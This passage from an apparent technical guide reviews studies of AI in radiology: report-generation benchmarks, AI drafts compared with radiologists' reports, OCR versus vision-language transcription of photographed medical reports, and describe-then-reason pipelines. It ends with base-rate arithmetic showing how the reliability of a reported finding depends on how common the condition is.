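ClinFusion is a vision-language model for radiographs and CT volumes from Alibaba's research institute and several partners. Yuan and colleagues had six radiologists rank four reports on each of 300 cases (100 chest X-rays, 100 chest CTs and 100 abdominal CTs). The reports came from ClinFusion alone, ClinFusion with tools, Gemini 3 Flash and Hulu-Med, an open medical model. The radiologists didn't know which system had written which report. They had the original image, so a system would not be penalized for reporting a real finding that was missing from the hospital's report.

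ClinFusion with tools ranked first for accuracy (few hallucinated findings), completeness (few omissions) and clinical usefulness. ClinFusion without tools also ranked above the two other models. The radiologists agreed fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.67, where 1 is complete agreement.

A ranking doesn't measure how many errors the best report contains. Yuan and colleagues also used a language model to sort findings into matched, missed and hallucinated, which gives a rough idea of the number. On chest CT, the larger ClinFusion model had the highest F1 of the models tested, 23.9 out of 100, and tools added 3.7 points. If it missed findings and invented them equally often, roughly three quarters of its findings would be wrong or absent from the radiologist's report. On abdominal CT, Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.4 and ClinFusion 16.1.

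This automatic measure agreed with the radiologists better than ten others did, but it picked their favourite of the four reports in only 55.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

The team also found that when ClinFusion wasn't told why the patient came, it described parts of the body that the radiologist's report didn't cover, and each extra finding counted as an error. An agent should therefore pass the doctor's question to the report generator, although a question that suggests a finding can bias the answer.

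### Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a commercial vision-language model for radiographs and mammograms. Its maker, Harrison.ai, tested it on an imitation of the examination that UK radiologists take, because the real questions are not public. The company chose the cases, estimated the pass marks and used a language model to mark the answers.

The main test had 16 papers, each with 25 abnormal radiographs and up to 125 marks. The average pass mark was 73.2. HR1.5+, the version of Harrison.Rad 1.5 that can consult other models, passed 62.5% of the papers, and Harrison.Rad 1.5 alone passed 50%. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none. Mall and colleagues put two of these models at a disadvantage by running GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and cutting Claude's answers at 100 tokens, about 75 words.

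On an older form of the examination, in which about half of the radiographs are normal, HR1.5+ passed 15.7% of the papers, while the model alone passed 24.3%. Mall and colleagues attribute the lower pass rate to HR1.5+'s longer, more detailed answers, which lose marks on normal images.

The company's main scoring method removes words for side and severity before it compares two reports, so it would mark the description with the pneumothorax on the wrong side as correct. A separate set of 534 multiple-choice questions did test sides. GPT-5.4 answered 88.2% correctly, Harrison.Rad 1.5 answered 85.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 77.3% and MedGemma 27B answered 50.2%. Guessing would score 33.3%.

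Some independent evidence is available on the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1. Mall and colleagues cite a study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, with radiologists from three centres, that found hallucination rates of 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1, 10.8% for Gemini 2.5, 19.3% for the report generator MAIRA-2 and 53.8% for MedRAX. In another evaluation, run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, raters found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of the radiologists' reports.

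### AI drafts compared with radiologists' reports

Radiologists make errors too. *RadCLARE*, a paper on software for finding errors in reports, cites an estimate that as many as 10% to 15% of US radiology reports contain an error, and lists mixing up left and right among the common types. A model's draft is therefore best compared with the report the patient would otherwise get.

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists, who were not told the source of each report, rated the hospital's own report and reports from five AI models for each patient. A "serious miss" in the table is a miss they judged both clinically significant and unacceptable. An acceptable report needed at most minor edits.

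| Source | Median length | Serious miss | Acceptable | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's radiologists | 5 words | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 words | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 words | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 words | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 words | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 words | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

The hallucination column counts only statements that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image or a note about the patient's history. An invented pneumothorax counts as a false finding and lowers the acceptability rating. These rates therefore can't be compared with the 74.4% that von der Stück and colleagues found.

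AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists, but at least one author is affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes it. The hospital's reports were also unusually short, and residents wrote most of those from the first two years. A five-word report is easy to recognise as the hospital's, and it can seem to miss things that its author saw but thought unimportant. The four open models, which a developer can download and use as a tool, all had more serious misses than the radiologists.

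Two other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's preliminary reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. The AI's reports had slightly more false findings (11.3% compared with 9.7%) and omissions (18.5% compared with 17.8%). In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts judged that 81% of MedGemma's chest X-ray reports would lead to the same decisions as the original reports or better ones.

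### Drafts in hospital use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafts in the daily work of a 12-hospital system in the US. The software wrote a draft within seconds of each radiograph, and radiologists edited it before signing. The researchers compared 11,980 of these reports with the same number the same radiologists wrote before they had the drafts.

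The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no such change over the same period. In a blinded review of 800 reports, other radiologists found no difference in clinical accuracy between the two groups. The radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts (0.14%) and 16 of the earlier ones (0.13%).

These results are for the final reports, after a radiologist had corrected the drafts. The amount of editing gives a rough idea of how good the drafts were. Radiologists typically changed, added or deleted about 3 words for every 10 in the draft for chest X-rays, and about 6 for every 10 for other radiographs. Many of these edits may have been stylistic.

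Huang and colleagues measured the drafts' errors directly for one dangerous finding. For about 11 weeks, software searched the drafts of 97,651 radiographs for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, without showing its alerts to the doctors. Of its 78 alerts, 56 were for real pneumothoraxes. Radiologists had called the clinical team about 33 unexpected, urgent pneumothoraxes, and the software had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain. The draft reported no significant pneumothorax in these cases, so a text-only agent that relied on the draft would have had no reason to look again.

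## Reading a photographed report

The woman in the first example also uploaded a phone photo of her report from March. Unlike her radiograph, the report already contains a radiologist's interpretation, so the tool only has to copy the words, and anyone holding the paper can check the copy. An error can still do a lot of harm, because the agent will treat the copied text as the radiologist's own statement.

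### Two routes from photo to text

In the first route, an OCR program finds the lines of text in the photo, recognises the characters and writes them out in its estimated reading order. A language model then works from this text alone. In the second route, a VLM transcribes the photo directly.

OCR often fails on tables. Suppose the woman also photographs a blood test. Her hospital wants to see it before a CT with contrast dye because creatinine shows how well the kidneys work.

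```
Test         Result   Unit     Normal range
Creatinine   1.2      mg/dL    0.6–1.3
Urea         38       mg/dL    15–45
```

If the page is tilted, the OCR program may read down the columns and return "Creatinine Urea 1.2 38 mg/dL mg/dL 0.6–1.3 15–45". A language model can usually match the results to the tests again. But if a fold hides the 1.2, the text contains only one result, and the model may assign the 38 to creatinine. *MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists missing entries and misaligned tables among the errors that OCR passes on, and notes that the language model can then report a normal finding as abnormal.

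OCR also garbles characters. A language model can repair "smaII Ieft effusi0n" because only one phrase fits, but not a number such as "1?.5", which could be any of ten values.

A VLM can use the layout to match each result to its row. But it writes by predicting likely text, so it may guess words it can't read. If the woman's thumb covers "left" in "There is a small left effusion", OCR will probably leave a gap or a few stray characters. The VLM may write "right", and a reader couldn't tell from the sentence that it was a guess. VLMs can invent text even without a photo. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to transcribe a note but attached no image, it returned a reminder to check the expiry date on the milk.

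### Test scores for the two routes

MedRepBench contains 1,925 images of Chinese medical reports, a mix of phone photos, screenshots and electronic documents. For laboratory reports, each model had to return five fields for every test. The score is recall, the share of the fields in the reference answer that the model returned correctly. A value counts only if the model also got the name of the test right.

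| Field | Llama 4 Maverick, image only | Llama 4 Maverick, image and OCR text | DeepSeek-V3, OCR text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test name | 88.5% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Value | 72.3% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Unit | 78.8% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Reference range | 77.6% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Abnormality flag | 75.8% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

Adding the OCR text raised the recall of values for all nine VLMs by 8 to 21 percentage points. The image seems to have added little once a model had this text, since DeepSeek-V3 did about as well from the text alone. From the image alone, the VLMs misread small print, mixed up columns and missed abnormality flags. Missing and wrong values lower recall equally, although wrong values are more dangerous.

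The design of the comparison favours OCR. Shang and colleagues built the reference answers by running OCR on the images and having a language model sort the text into fields. People who checked 200 of the reports agreed with over 97% of the fields, but some of the remaining errors may favour models that received similar text. They also removed blurred and cut-off pictures, which are the hardest for OCR, and tested only open models from 2025 or earlier.

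Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, got the opposite result with real phone photos. Staff at a clinic in India had photographed 340 printed reports of pregnancy ultrasounds, and the researchers transcribed 60 of them by hand to test eight systems. The character error rate is the number of characters that must be changed, added or deleted to correct a system's transcription, divided by the length of the original. The word error rate is calculated the same way, but with words.

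| System | Character error rate | Word error rate | Numbers copied exactly | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (OCR) | 18.9% | 27.6% | 75.6% | 0.6 |
| PaddleOCR (OCR) | 11.1% | 18.3% | 67.4% | 14.1 |
| docTR (OCR) | 10.8% | 17.3% | 88.4% | 0.8 |
| Surya (OCR) | 13.5% | 22.0% | 82.1% | 1.7 |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 (single OCR model) | 10.1% | 39.5% | 83.2% | 4.9 |
| InternVL3.5 4B (VLM) | 4.0% | 9.6% | 92.7% | 11.1 |
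| Phi-4 MM (VLM) | 3.5% | 7.5% | 94.4% | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (VLM) | 3.1% | 7.8% | 95.0% | 54.9 |

Among the OCR programs, Tesseract made more errors on blurred or shadowed photos, docTR on rotated ones, and Surya on thin paper with print showing through from the back. These problems hardly affected the VLMs, but the VLMs sometimes copied text from another document visible behind the report.

Neveditsin and colleagues removed punctuation before calculating the character and word error rates, so these rates don't count a lost decimal point, though the column for numbers does. For most OCR programs, copies with more wrong characters also tended to have more wrong numbers. For Qwen2.5-VL the two were almost unrelated. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a clean-looking copy from this model is no evidence that its numbers are right.

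The two studies disagree mainly because they used different OCR and different pictures. MedRepBench used an OCR system made for medical documents on pictures that had passed a quality check. Neveditsin and colleagues used free general-purpose OCR programs on unscreened photos from the clinic's phones. *DISCO* (2026) found no clear advantage for either route in extracting text from French prescriptions. A developer therefore has to compare the two routes on the kind of photo that users will send.

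### Newer models and phone photos

Programs that read documents have improved a lot since those studies. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) tests them on the same documents in five conditions: scanned, bent, photographed from a screen, badly lit and photographed at an angle. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) collects the scores. PP-StructureV3, a toolkit that chains several smaller programs, scores 84.7 out of 100 on scans, 59.3 on bent pages and 38.0 on pages photographed at an angle. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which combines such steps with a VLM, scores 94.7, 92.5 and 92.7 on the same three. The test documents are not medical, and an overall score doesn't show how many numbers are wrong.

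*MDPBench* (2026) includes two indoor photos and one outdoor photo of each document, some of them upside down or at an angle. According to the survey, which covers its results in 17 languages, errors were larger on photographed pages and in non-Latin scripts, particularly for open models.

Simple corrections to the photo can improve accuracy more than a better model. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes an app that runs OCR on handwritten prescriptions and then rereads the lines with a small VLM. Most of the improvement came from turning the cropped lines upright, which cut the character error rate on prescription lines by 36.7 percentage points. The VLM's rereading took 42.5 of the 61 seconds needed for a typical photo.

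Handwriting remains hard for general models. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on filling in a form from handwritten prescriptions, using 200 prescriptions from Indian clinics. GPT-5.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and Claude Opus 5 the lowest, 61.7%. These scores understate reading ability, because one field is for the active ingredient, which prescriptions rarely state. On hard-to-read fields that a person had deciphered, the models earned 46% to 51% of the available credit, compared with 64% to 70% on clear ones.

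The form also led the models to invent entries. GPT-5.6 filled in 7% of the fields that were blank on the prescription, and Claude Opus 5 filled in 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, which most often attempted the hard fields, also filled in the most blank ones. A tool that has to return a "comparison" field for every radiology report could likewise invent an earlier examination, so its form needs a "not on the page" option.

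### When a model corrects the page

A VLM can also change words that it could have read. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, produced 1,455 clearly printed pages of web text, changed about 5% of the characters and asked 15 systems to copy them. Some models wrote "problem" where the page had "prbolem".

On English pages with scrambled words, the researchers measured how often each system's errors in copying those words came from restoring the correct word. The share was 0% for Tesseract, docTR and Gemini 3 Flash, 24% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 59% for olmOCR, a VLM trained to transcribe documents. The problem therefore depends on the model, and a VLM made for OCR can be worse than a general one.

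The scrambled words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. The error rate on unchanged words rose from 0.4% to 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only from 0.35% to 0.41% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two models were almost equally accurate on clean pages, so a test using only clean pages would have missed the difference.

In a further test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word per page. It corrected 8% to 10% of the scrambled words with four to six letters, a range that includes "left", "right", "small" and "mild", and none with eight or more. Lee, Ak and colleagues didn't scramble words of fewer than four letters, so the test doesn't cover "no".

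Correcting typing errors in a report is usually harmless, but a model might also "correct" an unusual finding that is true. For example, it might change "right aortic arch" to "left aortic arch" because the aorta, the body's main artery, arches to the left in nearly everyone. The experiment used only misspelled words, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Small errors in a long report

The most dangerous copying errors change very few characters.

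| On the page | In the copy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "No pleural effusion" | "Pleural effusion" | The patient seems to have a finding that the radiologist ruled out |
| "0.8 cm nodule" | "8 cm nodule" | A small spot becomes a large mass |
| "Small left effusion" | "Small right effusion" | The effusion seems to have changed sides since March |
| "2 March 2026" | "2 March 2025" | A recent examination looks a year old |
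| One patient's report on top of another's | Lines from both | The agent attributes someone else's findings to the patient |

Omitting "No" and the space after it from a 1,500-character report gives a character error rate of 0.2%. The best system in the ultrasound study averaged 3.1%, so an error this small would not be noticeable in its score.

Good accuracy on each field can still leave many reports with an error. Suppose a results sheet has 20 fields, and the tool reads each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is

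```
0.98^20 = 0.67
```

About a third of the sheets would contain at least one error. If accuracy were instead 95%, the share of numbers that Qwen2.5-VL copied exactly, only 36% of the sheets would be fully correct. Getting 95% of the sheets fully correct would require just over 99.7% accuracy on each field.

Real errors are not independent, because a bad photo spoils many fields at once. If a model reads 100 sheets with 2,000 fields in total at 98% accuracy, it makes 40 errors. Independent errors would affect about 33 sheets. If they all come from five blurred photos with eight errors each, the other 95 sheets are perfect, and asking for five new photos would remove every error. A developer should therefore report the share of fully correct sheets as well as the accuracy per field.

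### Agreement between models

Checking whether several models agree seems like an easy way to find errors. In *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General-Purpose Vision-Language Models*, Bakhsheshi and Beigy (2025) gave Qwen-VL-Max, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick 100 images of blood reports, each with a question a patient might ask. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and compared them. The average similarity was 0.803, where 1 means identical in meaning, and they concluded that such models are promising for tools that explain blood reports to patients.

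The study did not check any answer against the report, so it did not measure accuracy. If all three models misread the same smudged digit, their answers would be very similar and all wrong. The measure also compares whole answers, and "Your ratio is 1.2, which is normal" differs from "Your ratio is 2.1, which is normal" only by two swapped digits. Two correct answers could score lower than that pair if one was short and the other explained the test at length.

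Comparing exact fields from two tools is more useful, provided the tools make different errors. If each tool independently misreads 2% of fields, both are wrong on 0.04% of them. If the same smudges cause both tools' errors, that figure could be as high as 2%. An OCR program and a VLM are a better pair than two VLMs because they tend to make different errors.

### Checks before the agent uses the text

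Software should first check that the photo is readable. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, gave models the records of patients at a hospital in Johannesburg, with the radiology reports as images. By mistake, the reports were only 128 by 128 pixels, so a line of 10-point type on an A4 page would be about 1.5 pixels tall, too small for anyone to read. The models returned diagnoses anyway, and the team noticed the mistake only while analysing a later review of 20 disputed cases. With readable reports, six of the seven models in the comparison scored higher, by 0.09 to 0.37 on a five-point scale. Ordinary code can measure the height of the text lines and ask for a new photo if they are too small.

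The next step is to copy the text before interpreting it, in a separate call that leaves out the user's question. A question about whether the fluid near the woman's lung has gone suggests what the blurred word might be. Separate calls also make it possible to test each step. In MedRepBench, the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL had the same average recall from images, 77.4%, but an automatic judge rated only 26% of the smaller model's explanations acceptable, compared with 68% of the larger one's. The explanations also covered narrative reports, which the recall score excluded.

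The copying prompt should state what to do with unreadable text. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, use a rule with three cases: copy clear characters, copy and mark characters that are damaged but recognisable, and leave a space for those that nobody could identify. An explicit mark is safer than a space, which a language model may overlook:

```
line 6: "There is a small [unreadable] pleural effusion."
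line 7: "No pneumothorax."
```

He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this rule on damaged documents. It scored 58 out of 100 on their test, compared with 35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and read ordinary text about as well as before. Models without such training often need a prompt to look for damage. In *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026), GPT-5 identified a degraded image as the problem in 36.5% of cases on its own and 89.5% with assistance. When something covered the relevant text, it identified the problem in 4.5% of cases on its own and 49.0% with assistance, so even a prompted model cannot be relied on to notice that a thumb is covering the text.

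The agent should then quote the line it relies on. Code can confirm that the quotation appears word for word in the copy, but not that the copy matches the page. The agent should also show the woman that part of the photo so she can check whether the word is "left" or "right".

Code can also compare each number with its printed range and with any "high" or "low" mark on the page. A creatinine of 38 mg/dL is 29 times the upper limit on the sheet, so the software should have the line read again. If the sheet marks a result as high but the copied value is normal, at least one of the value, the range and the mark is wrong. These tests catch a misplaced decimal point better than a single wrong digit, because a creatinine of 1.2 misread as 1.1 passes all of them. Radiology reports allow a similar check, because the impression usually repeats the main finding, and the side and size should match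 in both places.

The software should also compare the name, date of birth and examination date with what the user has provided, and ask the user about any differences. If the hospital offers the report as a digital file with selectable text, the agent should request that instead of a photo, because ordinary software can extract the text without character recognition.

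## Passing text instead of pixels to the reasoning model

The woman's agent now has a text description of this morning's radiograph and a copy of the March report. The language model reasons from the description as written, so its reasoning also lacks any detail the vision tool left out.

### What a description can hold

Suppose two patients each have a nodule in the upper part of the right lung. One nodule is 4 mm wide, smooth and full of calcium, which is usually harmless. The other is 18 mm wide with a spiky edge, which is often cancer. If the vision tool returns "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe" for both, the agent receives the same text for each patient and has no way to tell them apart.

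Information theory has a general version of this point, the data processing inequality. Call the patient's condition Y, the image V and the description D. If the tool writes D from V alone, then

```
I(Y; D) ≤ I(Y; V)
```

I(Y; V) measures, in bits, how much the image reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition, and I(Y; D) measures the same for the description. The two are equal only if the description keeps every detail relevant to the condition. The tool can add medical knowledge, such as "most small nodules are benign", but this gives the agent no information about this patient's nodule.

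The inequality applies only when the writer has nothing but the image. A radiologist who has read the history, scrolled through the whole scan or seen the biopsy result can include information that the image doesn't contain.

It also compares the description with everything in the image, which is more than any model can extract. A text-only model extracts nothing from a picture, so even a crude description helps it. A VLM with weak medical vision may get less from a radiograph than a specialist program can put into one sentence. A description therefore helps if the tool that wrote it extracts more from the image than the reasoning model would.

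### MedThinkVQA

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with image descriptions written by experts and with descriptions the models wrote themselves. Its benchmark, MedThinkVQA, uses cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online collection of teaching cases. Each question gives a short clinical history, the images and five possible diagnoses. The 720 test cases have about eight images each, usually from more than one kind of scan, and 30% include images from different dates.

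The team tried to ensure that the questions could not be answered without the images. They removed cases whose history gave away the diagnosis and cases that four text-only models all answered correctly. They also found that the correct option was the longest in over half of the cases, so they pruned the set to weaken this clue.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 57.2%, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 less than three points behind. MedGemma 27B scored 31.8%, and guessing would score 20%. Two clinicians, a radiologist and a surgeon, answered 74 of 96 sampled cases correctly (77.1%) from the same material.

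The models used the images. GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort scored 36.5% from the history alone and 52.9% with all the images. GPT-5's score rose with each additional 20% of the images, from 32.6% with none to 47.4% with 80%. The clinicians judged 88% of the images in their sample useful for the diagnosis. A pipeline that describes only one or two key images would discard much of this evidence.

#### Expert-written and self-written text

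In the main experiment, Yao and colleagues tested four models on 200 random test cases, adding text to the images. In one version, the text was the imaging summary from the Eurorad case, in which an expert combines the findings from all the images. In another, the model first wrote its own captions, summary or both, then answered with that text in its context. The percentages in the table are calculated from the changes in accuracy and the ratios to the starting values given in the paper.

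| Model | Images and history | With the expert's summary | With its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 35.0% | 76.5% | 22.5% to 31.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.5% | 82.0% | 25.5% to 28.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5% | 85.0% | 31.5% to 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 87.5% | 36.0% to 38.5% |

The expert's summary raised accuracy by 41.5 to 50.5 points, while the models' own text lowered it by 3 to 12.5 points in every version and for every model. With 200 cases, a loss of 3 points is six cases and could be chance. Chance does not easily explain losses in all twelve comparisons, even though they used the same cases.

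The models still had the images when they used their own text, so a perfect reader would have done no worse than with the images alone. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their own mistakes and the extra text drew attention away from the images, but they did not test these explanations separately. They also point to the self-written texts' low ROUGE-L scores (0.13 to 0.16), which are weak evidence because ROUGE-L compares wording.

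GPT-5 lost much of the benefit of the images when it wrote its own text first. It scored 32.6% from the history alone on the full test set and 45.5% with images on the 200 cases, a difference of about 13 points. Writing the text first lowered its score by 7 to 9.5 points. An agent that receives only the text is worse off because it can't also use the image.

The expert's captions, which describe one image at a time, helped 8 to 15 points less than the summary. Adding the captions to the summary gained only another 0.5 to 5 points.

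#### Where the models went wrong

The team used GPT-5 mini to split the models' explanations into steps and GPT-5 to judge each step. Of 1,509 wrong steps, 64% involved a missed or misread image, 39% faulty reasoning and 24% a gap in medical knowledge (a step could have several labels). Of the 182 wrong steps that were critical to the diagnosis, 69% had image errors.

Two medical experts checked 202 steps from 50 cases and found 44 errors. They attributed 34 (77%) to misread images and 10 (23%) to faulty reasoning.

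Longer reasoning made up for little of this. GPT-5.2 rose from 49.6% without extended reasoning to 54.9% at its highest setting. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, fell from 31.4% to 21.0% when it reasoned at length. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model repeating and building on its first misreading.

#### How far the result carries

The expert's summary can give the model more help than a good vision tool would. Eurorad contributors know the final diagnosis when they write, so the inequality above does not apply to their summaries. In one test case, an elderly patient has blood in the urine after an injury to the right side. The summary describes urine leaking from a breach where the kidney meets the ureter, and mentions the stent that doctors inserted. The correct option is a tear at that place, so a model that receives the summary only needs to match the two phrases and does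 not have to make a diagnosis. The team checked the clinical history for leaked diagnoses, but not the summaries.

The scores support this. GPT-5 nano answered 31.5% of questions correctly on its own and 82.0% with the summary. The two clinicians scored lower working from the images, but on a different sample. A plain list of observations would probably have helped the model less.

The cases and the format also limit the result. Doctors submit cases to Eurorad because they are instructive, so routine and normal scans are rare. The questions also give five answer options, which doctors don't have when diagnosing a real patient. When a case had too many options, the team preferred to keep the wrong answers that OpenAI's o4-mini had chosen, which makes the questions harder for models with similar weaknesses. The text experiment tested four models but not the strongest ones in the main test,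 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so we don't know how much relying on their own descriptions would lower their accuracy.

The experiment still shows that, given near-perfect text, even weak models choose well among five diagnoses, so the language part of a pipeline seldom limits its performance. ABRA, a test that gives agents a radiology viewer, similarly includes an oracle condition in which the agent receives correct findings.

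### When radiologists write the description

Other researchers have asked radiologists to describe images without knowing the diagnosis, which is closer to what a vision tool does. Severin Schramm's team at the Technical University of Munich had 12 doctors each write findings for 40 brain MRI scans, then gave the text to three language models, according to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*. The doctors gave their three most likely diagnoses before and after reading GPT-4.1's suggestions.

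| Who wrote the findings | Accuracy of the three models from that text | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists | 78.8% to 83.8% | 83.1% | 87.5% |
| Radiology residents | 71.8% to 77.6% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 63.2% to 67.1% | 43.2% | 62.6% |

The models were the same in every row, so the 12 to 20 point gap between the top and bottom rows comes from the descriptions. Independent experts rated the neuroradiologists' findings the most correct and complete, and the neurology and neurosurgery residents' findings the least.

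In the last row, the language model received only the residents' own words, and its suggestions raised their accuracy by 19.4 points. The residents had described features whose meaning they did not know, and the model matched those features to diseases. The neuroradiologists gained 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

Song and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, compared text and images as inputs to a single model, using 93 difficult chest-scan cases. Five thoracic radiologists and five residents described the findings in free text. Omnicuris, a medical education platform, reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right diagnosis 63.9% of the time from these descriptions and 52.7% of the time from the images. Its accuracy was 67.3% with the radiologists' text and 60.4% with the residents'.

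The residents' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2% when they saw the model's output, exceeding the model's accuracy alone. The thoracic radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly.

A ten-reader chest imaging study found a much larger gap, with 76% accuracy from radiologists' text and 27% from images. However, the text went to GPT-5 and the images to the older GPT-4o, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

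*A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* (Nguyen, Bronson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,852 cases and found an odds ratio of 0.29 for a correct diagnosis from images compared with text. If a model were right half the time from text, this ratio would make it right about 22% of the time from images. But 14 of the studies gave the model only written findings, 11 gave it images without written findings, and only three gave it both, so the comparison is mostly between different sets of cases. Many of the written findings came from quiz cases in journals and were written by people who knew the answer. The models tested were GPT-4o and older.

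In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on 203 bone and joint cases from eight hospitals. Text-only models given the radiologists' reports made the right diagnosis in up to 83.3% of cases, while no vision-language model (VLM) given the images reached 60%. The comparison changed the models as well as the input, and the VLMs dated from 2024. The VLMs also made little use of the images. When the team paired a patient's history with a scan of the wrong joint, the best model detected the mismatch in 35% of cases and GPT-4o in 8.8%.

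A radiologist's report can also help a model that has the images. Bassett and colleagues gave models scans with either readable or unreadable radiology reports, and most of the models scored higher with the readable ones.

These studies show that radiologists read images better than the models did, not that text is a better input than pixels. The gap is narrowing, since Gemini 3 Pro gained 11 points from the images in the Japanese board examination that Miki and colleagues used. In an agent, a vision tool takes the radiologist's place, so the pipeline could reach the accuracy achieved with radiologists' text if its tool described images as well as a radiologist.

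### When a model writes the description

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested a describe-then-reason pipeline. Four small VLMs (LLaVA, LLaVA-Med, Gemma and MedGemma) described images, and GPT-5.1 decided from the text alone whether a disease was present. Each of the four tasks had 50 images with the disease and 50 without.

The baseline was the small models' own answers to direct questions. The pipeline changed little on brain tumours, which are often a conspicuous mass, and MedGemma's F1 score rose from 83 to 84. It added about 10 points on pneumonia for the two stronger models and 23 on skin cancer for Gemma. All the models stayed near chance on the hardest task, breast cancer in microscope images.

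The gains are consistent with the inequality, because GPT-5.1 had no information that the small models lacked. The small models used their information badly when they had to answer directly. MedGemma's share of correct answers on pneumonia rose from 56% to 75% when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. LLaVA refused to answer 72% of the questions when it was free to write at length. Asking the small models for a description avoided both problems, and GPT-5.1, a stronger model, then drew the conclusion. GPT-5.1 could not help when the small models had extracted nothing useful from the image, as with the microscope slides.

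Two details of the set-up favour the pipeline. Half of the prompts asking for a description named the disease in question, so the text may reflect the prompt as well as the image. GPT-5.1 also had to answer yes or no, so it could not decline to answer even if declining was justified.

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that both read the image and reason about it. A VLM that reasons step by step usually describes the image first, and its later steps depend increasingly on that description. On five medical benchmarks, all seven models scored lower on average with step-by-step reasoning than with a one-word or one-phrase answer, by 1.4 points for Grok 4 Fast and 14.3 for Hulu-Med. On general benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning improved the score of the one model compared. Blurring the medical images hurt the step-by-step answers more than the short ones.

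On the SLAKE questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.9% with short answers and 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning. Giving it a description of the image from a stronger model raised these scores to 82.0% and 81.2%, and adding a box around the relevant region raised both to about 84%. Wrong boxes and descriptions made its step-by-step answers much worse, even though it still had the image.

These results suggest that the model that writes the description should be better at reading that kind of image than the model that reasons. Having a model describe a scan to itself before it answers is likely to make its answers worse, at least with models of this generation. A text-only reasoner is a sensible choice when it is much stronger than any available VLM. For this reason, *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) uses text as a common interface, so that developers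 can pair a vision model with any reasoner.

### The probability behind "consolidation present"

Even a good tool's sentence hides how likely it is to be true. Suppose a tool detects consolidation with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of the patients have it. Among 1,000 patients:

- 100 have consolidation, and the tool reports it in 85 of them.
- 900 do not, and the tool reports it in 90 of them.

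The tool's "no consolidation" is far more reliable than its "consolidation present", though both sound equally certain. The tool writes "consolidation present" 175 times and is right 85 times (49%). It writes "no consolidation" 825 times and is right 810 times (98.2%).

As with the effusions in the first section, the share of correct mentions depends on the patients.

| Patients | Share with consolidation | "Consolidation present" is right |
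|---|---|---|
| Healthy people at a screening | 1% | 8% |
| The example above | 10% | 49% |
| Patients whose doctor suspects pneumonia | 30% | 78% |

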